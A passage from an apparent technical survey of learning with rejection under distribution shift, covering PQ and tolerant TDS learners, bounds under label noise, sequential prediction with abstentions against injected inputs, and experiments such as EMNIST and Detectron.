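A larger R brings the bound closer to θ, but the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials must then be at most ε/(16R). The table compares the methods for θ = 2%, with every other error term at 0.5%. The PQ learner in the first row also uses Iterative Chow Filtering.

| Method | Error bound | Value at θ = 2% | Gap allowed between the polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion from a PQ learner | γ + η + θ + ε | 3.5% | 0.0000031 |
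| Spectral filtering | 2θ + ε | 4.5% | Squared gap of order ε |
| Iterative Chow Filtering, R = 2 | Rθ/(R − 1) + ε | 4.5% | 0.00016 |
| Iterative Chow Filtering, R = 11 | Rθ/(R − 1) + ε | 2.7% | 0.000028 |
| Iterative Chow Filtering, R = 101 | Rθ/(R − 1) + ε | 2.52% | 0.0000031 |

The first and last rows need equally accurate polynomials, but the direct method has the lower error bound. The conversion has to allow for the PQ learner's full rejection rate of 0.5% under P. The direct analysis limits this rate to about 0.02%, because the filter has little to remove when the shift is small.

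A larger R increases the running time by an amount that depends on the class, because the degree of the polynomials appears in the exponent. Raising R from 2 to 11 multiplies the known degree bound by about 30 for halfspaces under a Gaussian, and by about 840,000 for polynomial threshold functions of degree 2. For constant-depth circuits on uniform bit strings, the bound increases by about 20%, because the degree grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

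These circuits also benefit most from the newer filter, because the 2024 tolerant learner needed L2 sandwiching. The earlier TDS learner based on L1 sandwiching required matching Chow parameters, so it was not tolerant. Klivans and colleagues report that L1 sandwiching is now also enough for tolerant testable learning. Testable learning is a related problem without a separate test distribution, in which the learner checks an assumption about its own training inputs.

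### Accepting some large shifts

Goel and colleagues show that the spectral learner also accepts, with high probability, any test distribution Q under which no event is more than twice as likely as under P. Such a Q can be far from P, at a distance of up to 1/2.

For example, let P be the standard Gaussian and let Q be the same Gaussian restricted to inputs with x₁ > 0. The moment test rejects Q. But Q at most doubles the probability of any event, so it at most doubles every mean square and the error of any classifier. With α = 1, the filter allows mean squares of up to about 50, so it removes almost nothing, and accepting the test set is safe.

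The guarantee also covers distributions close to one of this kind. Suppose the test distribution Q draws 98% of its inputs from the half-Gaussian and 2% from anywhere. The bounds of Goel and colleagues imply that the filter removes at most about 4% of P, and therefore 8% of the half-Gaussian and 10% of Q. A learner with θ = 5% allows the filter to remove 2θ = 10%, so it accepts the test set.

The same reasoning applies to Iterative Chow Filtering. Ignoring sampling error, it removes almost nothing if no event is more than R times as likely under Q as under P. A larger R therefore also makes the learner accept a wider range of large shifts.

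### Is total variation the right measure?

Total variation works well for shifts in which a few inputs change completely, such as when 2% of a hospital's chest scans turn out to be scans of knees. It works much less well when every input changes slightly. If P is continuous and the test data contain the same values rounded to three decimals, the distance is 1, because the rounded values have probability zero under P. In high dimensions, even a smooth change can produce a large distance. If P is the standard Gaussian over images with 10,000 pixels, making every pixel brighter by a hundredth of a standard deviation gives a distance of about 0.38. A learner with θ = 2% need not accept the rounded test set or the brightened one.

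Total variation also doesn't depend on which inputs change. If 2% of test inputs are scans showing a new disease, a learner with θ = 2% has to accept the test set, even though it may mislabel all of those scans. A hospital might prefer to have the test set rejected, or to use a PQ learner that abstains on those scans.

Two papers from 2026 use measures that depend on the function class. Stavropoulos works with a discrepancy that fixes the learner's classifier h:

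the largest value, over all f in C, of Q(h ≠ f) − P(h ≠ f).

With noise-free labels, the error of h under Q is at most its error under P plus this discrepancy. The discrepancy never exceeds the total variation distance and can be much smaller. For thresholds with P uniform on [0, 1], rounding the inputs to three decimals produces a discrepancy of at most about 0.001.

With unlimited computing time, a learner could estimate this discrepancy from a number of samples proportional to the VC dimension and accept whenever it is at most about θ. The learner would accept the rounded test set and every test set within total variation distance θ, and its error would be at most θ plus small terms. But discrepancies are hard to compute in general, and the efficient tests certify a small discrepancy only when certain averages match almost exactly.

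Bun and colleagues study a similar measure, the fooling distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event in a fixed class. If the class contains all events, this is total variation, while a class of VC dimension d needs only about d/ε² samples. Neither paper builds tolerance into its definition, since Stavropoulos's TDS learners and Bun and colleagues' testers are required to accept only when the two distributions are equal.

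Goel and colleagues leave open the more ambitious aim of accepting whenever Q is close to any member of a wide family of well-behaved distributions. The learner for halfspaces through the origin that accepts every isotropic log-concave distribution comes close to this aim. The filters do not guarantee acceptance across such a family. Let P be the standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and Q the uniform distribution on a cube, scaled so that each coordinate has variance 1. This Q is log-concave, but the average of x⁴ for each coordinate is 1.8 instead of 3. A polynomial of degree 4 can add up these small differences over all 1,000 coordinates. When scaled to have mean square 1 under P, this polynomial has mean square about 60 under Q, above the spectral filter's limit of 50. Its square is far larger at nearly every point of the cube than is usual under P, so the filter removes almost the whole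 test set and the learner rejects.

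## Accuracy and abstention when labels are noisy

The error bounds for tolerant learners above assume noise-free labels, which are rare in practice. For instance, the hospital that supplies the test scans may use a slightly different definition of an abnormality from the one used for the training labels. The accuracy a learner can achieve then depends on the joint optimal error λ.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues split λ into two parts, λ_train and λ_test. Let f* be the function in C with the smallest sum of training error and test error, with ties going to the function with the lowest training error. Then λ_train is the training error of f* and λ_test is its test error. The lowest training error of any function in C is called opt, and it may be lower than λ_train. Suppose C contains only two thresholds, one with a cut-off at 5, which has a training error of 2% and a test error of 3%, and one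 with a cut-off at 6, which has errors of 1% and 9%. The first has the smaller sum, so λ_train is 2% and λ_test is 3%, while opt is 1%.

The learner can estimate opt from its training sample, but λ_train and λ_test, like λ itself, depend on the missing test labels.

An example shows why every error bound must depend on λ. Suppose P and Q both put all their mass on one input, whose training label is always negative and whose test label is positive with probability q. The learner sees the same data for every q, so it can only answer negative, and its error is q, which equals λ.

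Rejecting does not help here because P and Q are equal. A PQ learner that rejects the input rejects all of P, and a TDS learner must accept. Klivans and colleagues prove in general that no TDS learner can guarantee an error below a constant times λ.

### Why noise costs a PQ learner √λ

In PQ learning, label noise can push the sum of the selective error and the rejection rate far above λ. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a class of VC dimension 1. For every λ up to 1/4, they construct distributions on which this sum is at least √λ/2 on average, whatever the learner does.

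The class contains the functions that are positive on exactly one whole number and negative on all others. For λ = 0.01%, the construction looks like this:

- P gives each number from 1 to 100 a probability of 0.01%, and gives the number 101 the remaining 99%.
- All training labels are negative.
- Q is uniform on the numbers from 1 to 100.
- One of these 100 numbers, picked at random, has a positive test label. The other 99 have negative test labels.

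The function that is positive only on the secret number errs on 0.01% of training inputs and no test inputs, so λ = λ_train = 0.01%.

The training labels contain no trace of the secret number. If the learner rejects all 100 numbers, its rejection rate is 1%. If it answers negative on all of them, its selective error is 1%. Mixing the two doesn't help, because each number that the learner rejects adds 0.01% to the rejection rate and takes only 0.01% off the expected error. Answering positive on a number is almost always wrong. The total is therefore at least 1%, which is √λ and a hundred times λ. (The theorem's factor of 1/2 covers values of λ for which 1/√λ is not a whole number.)

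The construction uses 100 rare numbers because that is the worst case for the learner. With k rare numbers, rejecting them all gives a loss of kλ, and answering negative on them gives a loss of 1/k. The first loss is small when k is small, and the second is small when k is large, because Q then puts little probability on the one number the learner gets wrong. The worst case is where the two losses are equal, at k = 1/√λ.

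Unlike the earlier lower bound of √(d/n) for noise-free labels, this bound does not shrink as the training sample grows, because the secret number is mislabelled every time it appears in the training data. Similarly, if radiologists always miss a certain rare disease, no number of scans they label will reveal the mistake.

Random label errors do less harm. In the Massart noise model, each input's training label is wrong with a probability that may vary from input to input but never exceeds a limit ν below 1/2, so the true labelling function f is still the best guess on every input. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a PQ learner can reach its noise-free guarantee under this noise, as long as errors are measured against f rather than against noisy test labels.

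The learner first runs ERM on a very large extra sample, which gives a classifier that almost never differs from f under P. It then uses this classifier to relabel n fresh training inputs, which with high probability removes every wrong label, and runs Rejectron on them. Ignoring constants, the extra sample must contain about d·n²/(δ²(1 − 2ν)²) examples, which is about 600 billion for d = 10, n = 10,000, δ = 5% and ν = 10%.

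### Error bounds for a given rejection rate

Rejectron must also be modified when the noise is arbitrary. In the noise-free version, its weight Λ is so large that the search excludes any function that disagrees with the trained classifier h on even one training point. With noisy labels, f* may disagree with h on some training points, so the loop could stop while the two still disagree on many test points.

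Goldwasser and colleagues therefore lower Λ. Suppose f* errs on a fraction ν of the training points. ERM ensures that h errs no more often, so h and f* disagree on at most a fraction 2ν of these points. When the loop stops, the score of f* is at most ε, so f* and h disagree on at most a fraction 2Λν + ε of the test points that Rejectron accepts. Each round also rejects a share of the test points at least Λ times the share of the training points it rejects, so all rounds together reject at most 1/Λ of the training points.

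A larger Λ means fewer rejections but more errors, and the best balance is at a Λ of order 1/√ν. Ignoring terms that vanish as the samples grow, the theorem bounds the selective error by 2√(2λ_train) + 2λ_test and the rejection rate by 4√(2λ_train). If λ_train and λ_test are both 0.1%, Λ is about 11, the error is at most 9.1% and the rejection rate is at most 17.9%. These bounds match the lower bound up to constants, but they require an exact ERM routine.

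The polynomial filters avoid that routine when P is well behaved. Goel and colleagues proved in 2024 that their filter, run with a rejection rate of at most η, gives a selective error of O(λ/η) + ε. The hidden constant is large because their proof splits squared differences between polynomials several times, and each split adds a factor to the bound. The steps as written give about 25,000·λ_train/η. For λ_train = 0.1% and η = 5%, this is more than 500, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

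For Iterative Chow Filtering, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced the constant to 1. Their PQ learner has a selective error of at most

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

The three noise terms enter at different points in the proof:

1. The learner trains h to a training error of about opt, and f* has training error λ_train. Under P, the two therefore disagree on at most a fraction λ_train + opt of inputs.
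2. The filter runs with R = 1/η. By the transfer lemma, the disagreement between h and f* on the accepted test points is at most R times their disagreement under P, plus a small term.
3. Wherever h agrees with f*, it is wrong only if f* is wrong, which adds at most λ_test.

Suppose λ_train, opt and λ_test are all 0.1%. With η = 5%, the bound is 0.1% + 0.2%/0.05 = 4.1%, plus ε. Noise in the test labels adds only 0.1 percentage points, but the filter can magnify the training noise twentyfold.

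A variant of the whole-number construction shows that this magnification is nearly unavoidable. Let P give each of 100 rare numbers a probability of 0.1%, so that λ_train is 0.1% and both opt and λ_test are zero. A learner with a rejection rate of at most 5% can reject at most 50 of these numbers. In at least half of all cases, the learner does not reject the secret number, and its error is then at least 1%. The upper bound for this example is 0.1%/0.05 = 2%, twice this lower bound. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether better bounds hold for other classes and distributions, even with unlimited computing time.

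### Choosing the rejection rate

A user who wants both few errors and few rejections would choose η so that (λ_train + opt)/η equals η, which gives

η = √(λ_train + opt).

In the example this is about 4.5%, and the selective error is then at most 4.6%. Since opt is at most λ_train, both limits are of order √λ when λ is small, and the lower bound rules out anything much better.

Goel and colleagues point out that this choice requires the user to know λ. Without knowing λ, the user can still run the learner with any η but cannot compute the resulting error bound. In the example, the bound is 20.1% at η = 1% and 1.1% at η = 20%.

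The training error is not a safe substitute for λ. In the construction with λ = 0.01%, the function that is positive only on 102 fits all the training labels, so opt is zero. A user who concludes that the labels are noise-free might set η to 0.1%. The guarantee then allows an error of 10%, compared with 1% at the best η. To choose η well, the user needs outside knowledge, such as an audit of how often the radiologists and the test labels can differ.

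### Why rejecting the whole set costs less

A TDS learner's error on an accepted test set is proportional to λ, not √λ. With the standard bound of λ + opt + ε, it is at most 0.3% plus ε in the example, compared with 4.1% for the PQ learner.

Unlike a PQ learner, a TDS learner may reject a whole test set when Q magnifies the noise. In the construction with λ = 0.01%, Q makes each rare number 100 times as likely as P does. A PQ learner with a rejection rate below 1% still has to answer on some of these numbers. A TDS learner can detect that P and Q differ by comparing how often functions in the class disagree under each. For instance, the function that is positive only on 101 and the function that is positive only on 102 disagree on 99% of P and on none of Q. The learner therefore rejects the test set and makes no errors.

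The same difference shows up in the parameter R of Iterative Chow Filtering. A PQ learner needs a low rejection rate, so it has to use a large R, which can multiply the training noise by R (for example, by 20).

A tolerant TDS learner can use R = 2. The filter may then reject up to half of P when the shift is large, but this does no harm, because the learner rejects the whole test set whenever the filter removes too much of it. Its error on an accepted test set is at most

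λ_test + R·(λ_train + opt) + Rθ/(R − 1) + ε.

For θ = 1% and R = 2, with the same noise as before, this is 0.1% + 0.4% + 2% = 2.5%, plus ε. Most of it comes from the tolerance and would remain even with clean labels.

Knowing λ also matters less to the user. The bound is smallest at R = 1 + √(θ/(λ_train + opt)), which is about 3.2 in the example and lowers the error to 2.2%. The user can't compute this R, but the bound at R = 2 is never more than twice the smallest one, whatever λ is. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also state a version with R close to 1, which reduces the noise terms to λ + opt but adds 4√θ. At θ = 1%, that term alone is 40%, so this version is useful only for extremely small tolerances.

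Building the tolerant learner from a PQ learner gives a much weaker result. At the best rejection rate of 4.5%, the selective error (4.6%), η (4.5%) and θ (1%) add up to about 10%, plus ε. The square root reappears because the PQ learner must work for every Q, including those that the TDS learner would reject anyway.

### Why this does not contradict the equivalence theorem

The theorem that distribution-free PQ and TDS learning are equivalent assumes noise-free labels. With noisy labels, TDSBoost still turns a TDS learner into a PQ learner, but the error grows from order λ to order λ/η. This increase disappears when labels are noise-free because λ is then zero. The lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues implies that no other conversion can avoid an increase of this kind when labels are noisy.

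The whole-number construction also shows how the loss arises. Suppose one of TDSBoost's regions contains exactly the numbers from 1 to 100. P and Q are both uniform within this region, so the TDS learner must accept. It labels every number negative and has an error of 1%.

This satisfies the TDS guarantee because the noise within the region is no longer small. The secret number makes up 0.01% of all training inputs but 1% of those in the region, so λ for the region alone is 1%. Dividing P into regions can therefore concentrate the noise, just as a shifted Q can.

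### What each refusal guarantees as the shift grows

The table at the end compares the guarantees for test sets at four distances from the training distribution. Every row uses 0.1% for λ_train, opt and λ_test, and leaves out ε. In a half-shifted test set, half the inputs might come from P and the other half might be inputs that P never produces.

The PQ learner rejects at most η plus the total variation distance under Q. When η is 5%, it therefore answers at least 45% of a half-shifted test set. Its wrong answers make up at most 4.1% of the whole set, so up to 9% of the answers it gives may be wrong. With Iterative Chow Filtering, the learner rejects less than the definition allows when the shift is small. At a distance of 1%, the filter removes at most about 1.05% of Q, ignoring sampling error, while the definition allows 6%.

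The error limits in the table hold for the worst Q at each distance, or for the worst Q that a TDS learner accepts. On an unshifted test set, all three learners err on at most 0.3% of inputs, because h and f* disagree on at most 0.2% and f* errs on 0.1%. A shift of 1% raises this limit to 1.3%. But a user who doesn't know the size of the shift can rely only on the limits in the table.

| Test set | Distance between P and Q | PQ learner, η = 5% | TDS learner without tolerance | TDS learner, θ = 1% and R = 2 |
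|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 0 | Answers at least 95% of inputs; at most 4.1% wrong | Accepts; at most 0.3% wrong | Accepts; at most 2.5% wrong |
| Slightly shifted | 1% | Answers at least 94%; at most 4.1% wrong | May reject the set; if it accepts, at most 0.3% wrong | Accepts; at most 2.5% wrong |
| Half shifted | 50% | Answers at least 45%; at most 4.1% wrong | May reject the set; if it accepts, at most 0.3% wrong | May reject the set; if it accepts, at most 2.5% wrong |
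| Wholly shifted | 100% | May reject every input; at most 4.1% wrong | May reject the set; if it accepts, at most 0.3% wrong | May reject the set; if it accepts, at most 2.5% wrong |

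## Test points that arrive one at a time

The learners described so far receive a whole batch of test inputs before they decide what to reject. That suits the detector for offensive images that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, which runs once a day and flags rejected images for inspection. A self-driving car, however, has to act on each input as it arrives. When points arrive one at a time, the interval learner can no longer count the test points in each gap. But the learner often receives the correct label soon after each decision and can learn from it.

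### When an adversary picks every input

Feedback doesn't help much if an adversary controls the whole sequence. Suppose the learner knows only that a threshold's cut-off lies between 0 and 1. The adversary presents 1/2, then the midpoint of the half that contains the cut-off, and so on. If the cut-off is uniformly random, both labels are equally likely in every round, so the learner must either abstain or accept a 50% chance of error each time, even though thresholds have VC dimension 1.

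*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that may not make mistakes but may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, each time receiving the correct answer afterwards. The simplest algorithm in the paper, like Rivest and Sloan's, answers only when all functions that fit the labels so far agree. The correct answer received after each abstention rules out at least one function, so a learner with a class of |C| functions abstains at most |C| − 1 times. In one example, a bar has 20 regular guests, and the learner predicts whether a given group of them will have a fight. One guest starts a fight whenever present, unless a second guest is there to prevent it. There are 380 possibilities for who these two are, so the learner abstains at most 379 times, although the guests can form more than a million different groups.

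Allowing even one mistake can help enormously. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider functions that are positive on exactly one string of n bits. A learner that may never err can need 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions. If it may err once, it needs none, because it can answer negative until it is wrong. For any finite class, k mistakes reduce the number of abstentions to at most

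(k + 1) · |C|^(1/(k+1)).

For a threshold with 2²⁰ possible cut-offs, the limit on abstentions is about a million if no mistakes are allowed, 2,048 if one is allowed, and 128 if three are allowed. But for any fixed number of allowed mistakes k, the limit grows without bound as the class grows. Thresholds and intervals on the real line, which has infinitely many possible cut-offs, are impossible to learn in this model.

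### Free abstentions on inserted inputs

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, limit the adversary's influence without limiting how many inputs it may choose. The adversary first fixes a distribution P and a labelling function f in C. Each of T rounds then has three steps:

1. The adversary either inserts an input of its choice or lets nature draw a clean one from P. It must decide before it sees the draw.
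2. The learner sees the input and answers or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label, but not whether the input was clean.

Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts as one only if the input was clean. The number of wrong answers corresponds to the selective error in PQ learning, and the number of abstentions on clean inputs corresponds to the rejection rate.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer that guesses which branch of a program will run next and starts work on it early. A wrong guess wastes work, while waiting loses only the speed-up. That loss matters for ordinary inputs but not for an attacker's.

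Thresholds are now easy to learn. The learner abstains on any input between the largest positive and the smallest negative input so far, so it never errs. After n clean inputs, the newest is equally likely to be any of the n. It can fall in the gap only if it is the closest clean input to the cut-off on its side, so the learner abstains on it with probability at most 2/n. Inputs inserted by the adversary can only narrow the gap. Of 10,000 clean inputs, the learner therefore abstains on at most about 19 on average, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

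For a single interval, a learner that never errs would abstain on almost every input until it received a positive one. The learner of Goel, Hanneke and colleagues instead checks the nearest earlier input on each side of the new one. If both have the same label, it predicts that label; otherwise it abstains. It makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals a point inside the interval. The interval has two ends, so the learner abstains about 35 times over 10,000 clean inputs.

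### When the learner knows P

For general classes, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues first assume that the learner knows P. They measure the learner's uncertainty by ρₖ, the probability that the functions consistent with the labels so far can label k fresh inputs from P in every possible way. Their learner starts with k equal to the VC dimension d and lowers k as the uncertainty shrinks. It makes at most d² · ln(T) mistakes and 6d clean abstentions on average. They conjectured that d² could be replaced by d.

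Blanchard and colleagues proved this in November 2026 by combining all values of k in one quantity:

Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d · ρ_d.

Here ρ₀ is 1 as long as some function fits the labels. For each new input, the learner computes Θ separately for the remaining functions that label the input positive and those that label it negative. It abstains if both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.

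A mistake leaves only the functions with the smaller value, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never drops below 1, the learner makes at most

d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

mistakes. Clean abstentions are rare for a different reason. If both groups of functions can label the same k points in every way, then all the remaining functions together can do so for those k points plus the new input. Both values can be large only if the new input extends many sets of points like this. Sets of k + 1 points carry β times the weight of sets of k points in Θ, which limits how often a clean input can do so. The learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β.

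With β = T, this gives at most two clean abstentions on average. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, the limit on mistakes is about 320, compared with about 920 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions for the 2023 algorithm.

For example, with thresholds and P uniform on [0, 1], Θ is 1 plus T times the length of the gap. The learner answers everywhere as long as the gap is longer than 1/T, and every mistake at least halves the gap. With T = 10,000, it makes at most 15 mistakes, and it starts to abstain only when, on average, less than one of 10,000 clean inputs would fall into the gap.

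### When P is unknown

A learner that doesn't know P can rely only on past inputs, which mix clean and inserted ones. For classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues showed that such a learner can limit both its mistakes and its abstentions on clean inputs to about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dimension of the rectangles. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that √T is unavoidable even for VC dimension 1.

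For T = 10,000, their construction uses a tree in which every node has 100 children. Each function in the class is positive on one path from the root and negative elsewhere. The rounds form 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the secret path, and exactly one of these children is positive. One block, picked at random, contains the clean inputs, and the adversary inserts the inputs in the other 99 blocks.

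The learner cannot identify the clean block, so each abstention has a 1% chance of adding to its loss. If it answers on a child it has not seen before, it is wrong with probability at least about 1%. It faces this choice in a constant fraction of the 10,000 rounds, so its total loss is proportional to √T, which is 100 here. A learner given P would identify the clean block and abstain in the other 99 without loss.

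Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension d. Over T rounds, its mistakes and its abstentions on clean points both grow roughly as T^(3/4), if the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this rate to √(dT) and proved that no learner can improve on it for every class by more than a constant factor. For d = 10 and a million rounds, √(dT) is about 3,200. If the learner knows P, the limits are 480 mistakes and two abstentions on clean points.

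The new learner looks for sets of past inputs whose labels could all be changed without contradicting the rest of the record. It gives each set of k inputs the weight βᵏ and adds up the weights. It doesn't use an average because an adversary could repeat one input many times to make the share of uncertain inputs look tiny, and repeats do not dilute a sum in this way.

The learner uses this sum the same way it used Θ. Each mistake reduces the sum by at least a quarter, and any other round increases it by at most a factor of 1 + β, so the number of mistakes is at most proportional to βT. An argument about random order, like the one for thresholds, limits the number of clean abstentions to about d/β. Giving older inputs more weight removes a logarithmic factor. The two limits are about equal when β = √(d/T).

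If the adversary can react to earlier clean inputs, similar bounds are known only for classes with extra structure, such as halfspaces. The algorithms can also take time exponential in d. All these results assume noise-free labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) extends the model to random labels, where an inserted input gets its label from the same conditional distribution as a clean one.

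### Stopping instead of abstaining

When an agent acts in the world, each action affects what it sees next. A driving program that declines to choose an action cannot just wait for the next input. *Learning When to Stop*, by Goel, Pei and Wang, therefore lets the agent stop permanently, for instance by pulling over.

The agent imitates an expert. It receives complete runs from a training environment, with the expert's action in every state, and runs from a changed test environment that show only the states. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows where drivers went but not how they steered. The expert's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is the same in both environments and belongs to a known finite class Π. The agent may stop in at most a fraction ε of training runs. In the test environment, its average cost before stopping may exceed the expert's cost over the same stretch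 by at most ε.

The SeqRejectron algorithm picks a base policy that matches all the expert's actions in the training runs. It then selects other policies, called validators, that also match those actions. The agent follows the base policy until a validator would act differently, then stops.

The expert's policy also matches the training data, but the learner does not know which matching policy it is. Whichever it is, at least one validator must usually disagree with the base policy no later than the expert's policy does. A few validators are enough. If the expert's policy and K validators were all random draws from the same distribution, each of the K + 1 policies would be equally likely to disagree with the base policy first on any test run, so the expert's would come strictly first with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 20 validators, that is less than 5%. A minimax argument from game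 theory then gives a way to draw validators that works for every possible expert policy.

If the total cost of a run is bounded, the number of runs needed for deterministic policies is proportional to log|Π|/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and does not otherwise depend on the length of a run. Applying Rejectron separately at each of H steps would multiply the bound by H², which is a million for runs of 1,000 steps. The constants are still large. With a million policies and δ = 5%, limiting both the stopping rate and the excess cost (as a share of the largest possible cost) to 6% takes about 5.8 million runs of each kind.

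If policies choose actions at random, two of them may differ slightly at every step without clearly disagreeing. SeqRejectron then adds up the differences and stops when the sum exceeds a fixed threshold. If no policy in Π matches the expert exactly, both limits grow with √Δ, where Δ is the probability that the best policy in Π departs from the expert during a run. Label noise has a similar square-root effect in PQ learning.

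Goel, Pei and Wang tested a simplified version on five simulated tasks, with 30 labelled training runs each. In the test environments, the pendulum was 40% heavier than in training, the three Atari games ran in harder modes, and the walking robot's motors had 40% of their normal torque. When the agent stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the base policy and the expert this closed. The stopping budget was chosen to keep stops in training at or below about 5%.

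| Task | Gap closed in the test environment | Training runs in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| Walking robot | 51% | 1.6% |

The score does not penalize early handovers, so an agent that handed over at the first step of every test run would score 100%. The careful choice of validators clearly helped only for the pendulum. There, at a 5% stopping rate in training, carefully chosen validators closed 99.8% of the gap and randomly chosen ones closed 73%. In the other tasks, random validators did about as well. Having validators that could disagree with the base policy at all mattered more. For the walking robot, validators trained to disagree on test runs closed 51% of the gap, and plain copies of the base policy closed 16%. When the robot received a single shove at the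 start, SeqRejectron closed none of the gap, because the later states looked like those in training.

### What the learner needs in each setting

The last column of the table gives the rate at which errors and rejections shrink, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For runs, it shows how fast the stopping rate and the excess cost shrink.

| Setting | What the learner receives | Rate |
|---|---|---|
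| Batch | n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled test inputs | √(d/n) |
| One at a time, P known | P, and the correct label after each of T inputs | d/T |
| One at a time, P unknown | The correct label after each of T inputs | √(d/T) |
| Whole runs, deterministic policies | n training runs with actions and n test runs without | √(log\|Π\|/n) |

The lack of test labels limits the batch learner. The whole-number example used to prove its lower bound becomes easy with feedback, because a learner that predicts negative on every number it has not yet seen labeled positive makes at most d mistakes and never abstains.

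A sequential learner that doesn't know P has the labels but doesn't know whether any given input is clean. Edelman and Goel leave open how many clean samples it would need to approach the bounds for a known P. SeqRejectron doesn't need test labels or knowledge of P, but someone must record the expert in the test environment before the agent is deployed there.

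## Experiments with both kinds of rejection

Apart from the trials of SeqRejectron, nearly all the results so far are theorems. Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small experiment on rejecting single points. Later experiments are mostly about rejecting whole test sets, but they use Rejectron's idea of looking for classifiers that fit the training data and disagree on the test inputs.

### Handwritten letters

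The experiment used EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. The training data were 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t), with 7,000 images of each. Goldwasser and colleagues set aside another 3,000 images of each letter, and these 24,000 images formed half of each of two test sets:

- In the natural test set, the other half consisted of capital versions of the same letters.
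- In the adversarial test set, the other half consisted of repeated mistakes. For each letter, the adversary took the first reserved image that the trained classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies of it. Each copy differed from the original in one pixel, by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.

The experiments used two trained classifiers, a random forest of 100 decision trees and a neural network with four layers. The forest misclassified 3.6% of new lower-case letters, and the network misclassified 1.3%.

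They used the most basic form of URejectron, with a single round. They trained a second model to tell training images from test images, and rejected every image that this model scored as too likely to be a test image. They varied the threshold for this score and plotted the rejection rate under P against the selective risk, the error rate among the test images that the learner answered. On both test sets, a suitable threshold kept both rates low, and most of the rejected images were capitals or adversarial copies.

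For comparison, Goldwasser and colleagues ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain. They set it to answer about 70% of inputs.

| Test images | Rejected | Errors among answered images |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters only | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Natural test set | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial test set | 24.0% | 76.8% |

(The last error rate is too high for a set in which half the images are ordinary letters, so it probably refers to the adversarial copies alone.)

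SelectiveNet handles capitals well because many of them look unfamiliar individually. It fails on the copies because each looks like an ordinary letter and only their number is unusual. This confirms the earlier argument that a learner needs the test points before it chooses what to reject.

However, the adversary in this experiment was easy to catch. It used only eight images, and a model can easily learn to recognize 3,000 near-copies of the same image. The random forest has an error rate of 3.6%, so it misclassifies about 860 of the 24,000 reserved images. An adversary could have used all the misclassified images and copied each only about 28 times.

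### Detectron: using disagreement to test a batch

Ginsberg and colleagues turned Rejectron's idea into a test for a whole batch of inputs, which they called Detectron. It starts from a classifier already in use and an unlabelled batch, and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier so that it still gives the correct labels on the training data but differs from the original on the batch.
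2. Set aside the inputs on which the copy now disagrees, and repeat with a new copy on the rest of the batch, using at most five copies.
3. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagrees with the original.
4. Raise an alarm if this rate is higher than in 95% of comparison runs, which apply the same procedure to batches from the training distribution.

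The comparison runs are necessary because a large network can learn to disagree on almost any inputs. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained the copies for too long, the disagreement rate approached 100% on both shifted and unshifted batches, which made the test useless. So they stopped training a copy once its accuracy on unseen data from the training distribution fell by more than 5%.

A second version of Detectron uses entropy instead of the disagreement rate. It averages the predictions of the original model and its copies, then measures how uncertain the average is.

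Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on three shifts that are known to do harm:

- CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of test photographs for CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%.
- Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue, some with cancer. On images from a hospital that was absent from the training data, accuracy fell from 93% to 81%.
- UCI Heart Disease contains patient records. The training data came from Cleveland and Hungary, and the test data from Switzerland and Long Beach. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, fell from 0.88 to 0.70.

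The table shows how often each method detected the shift, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column gives the best result of any competing method, chosen separately for each row. The competing methods included ensembles of independently trained networks, classifiers trained to tell training inputs from test inputs, and several statistical tests for comparing two samples.

| Dataset | Batch size | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) | Best competitor |
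|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| UCI Heart Disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| UCI Heart Disease | 20 | 57% | 88% | 51% |
| UCI Heart Disease | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

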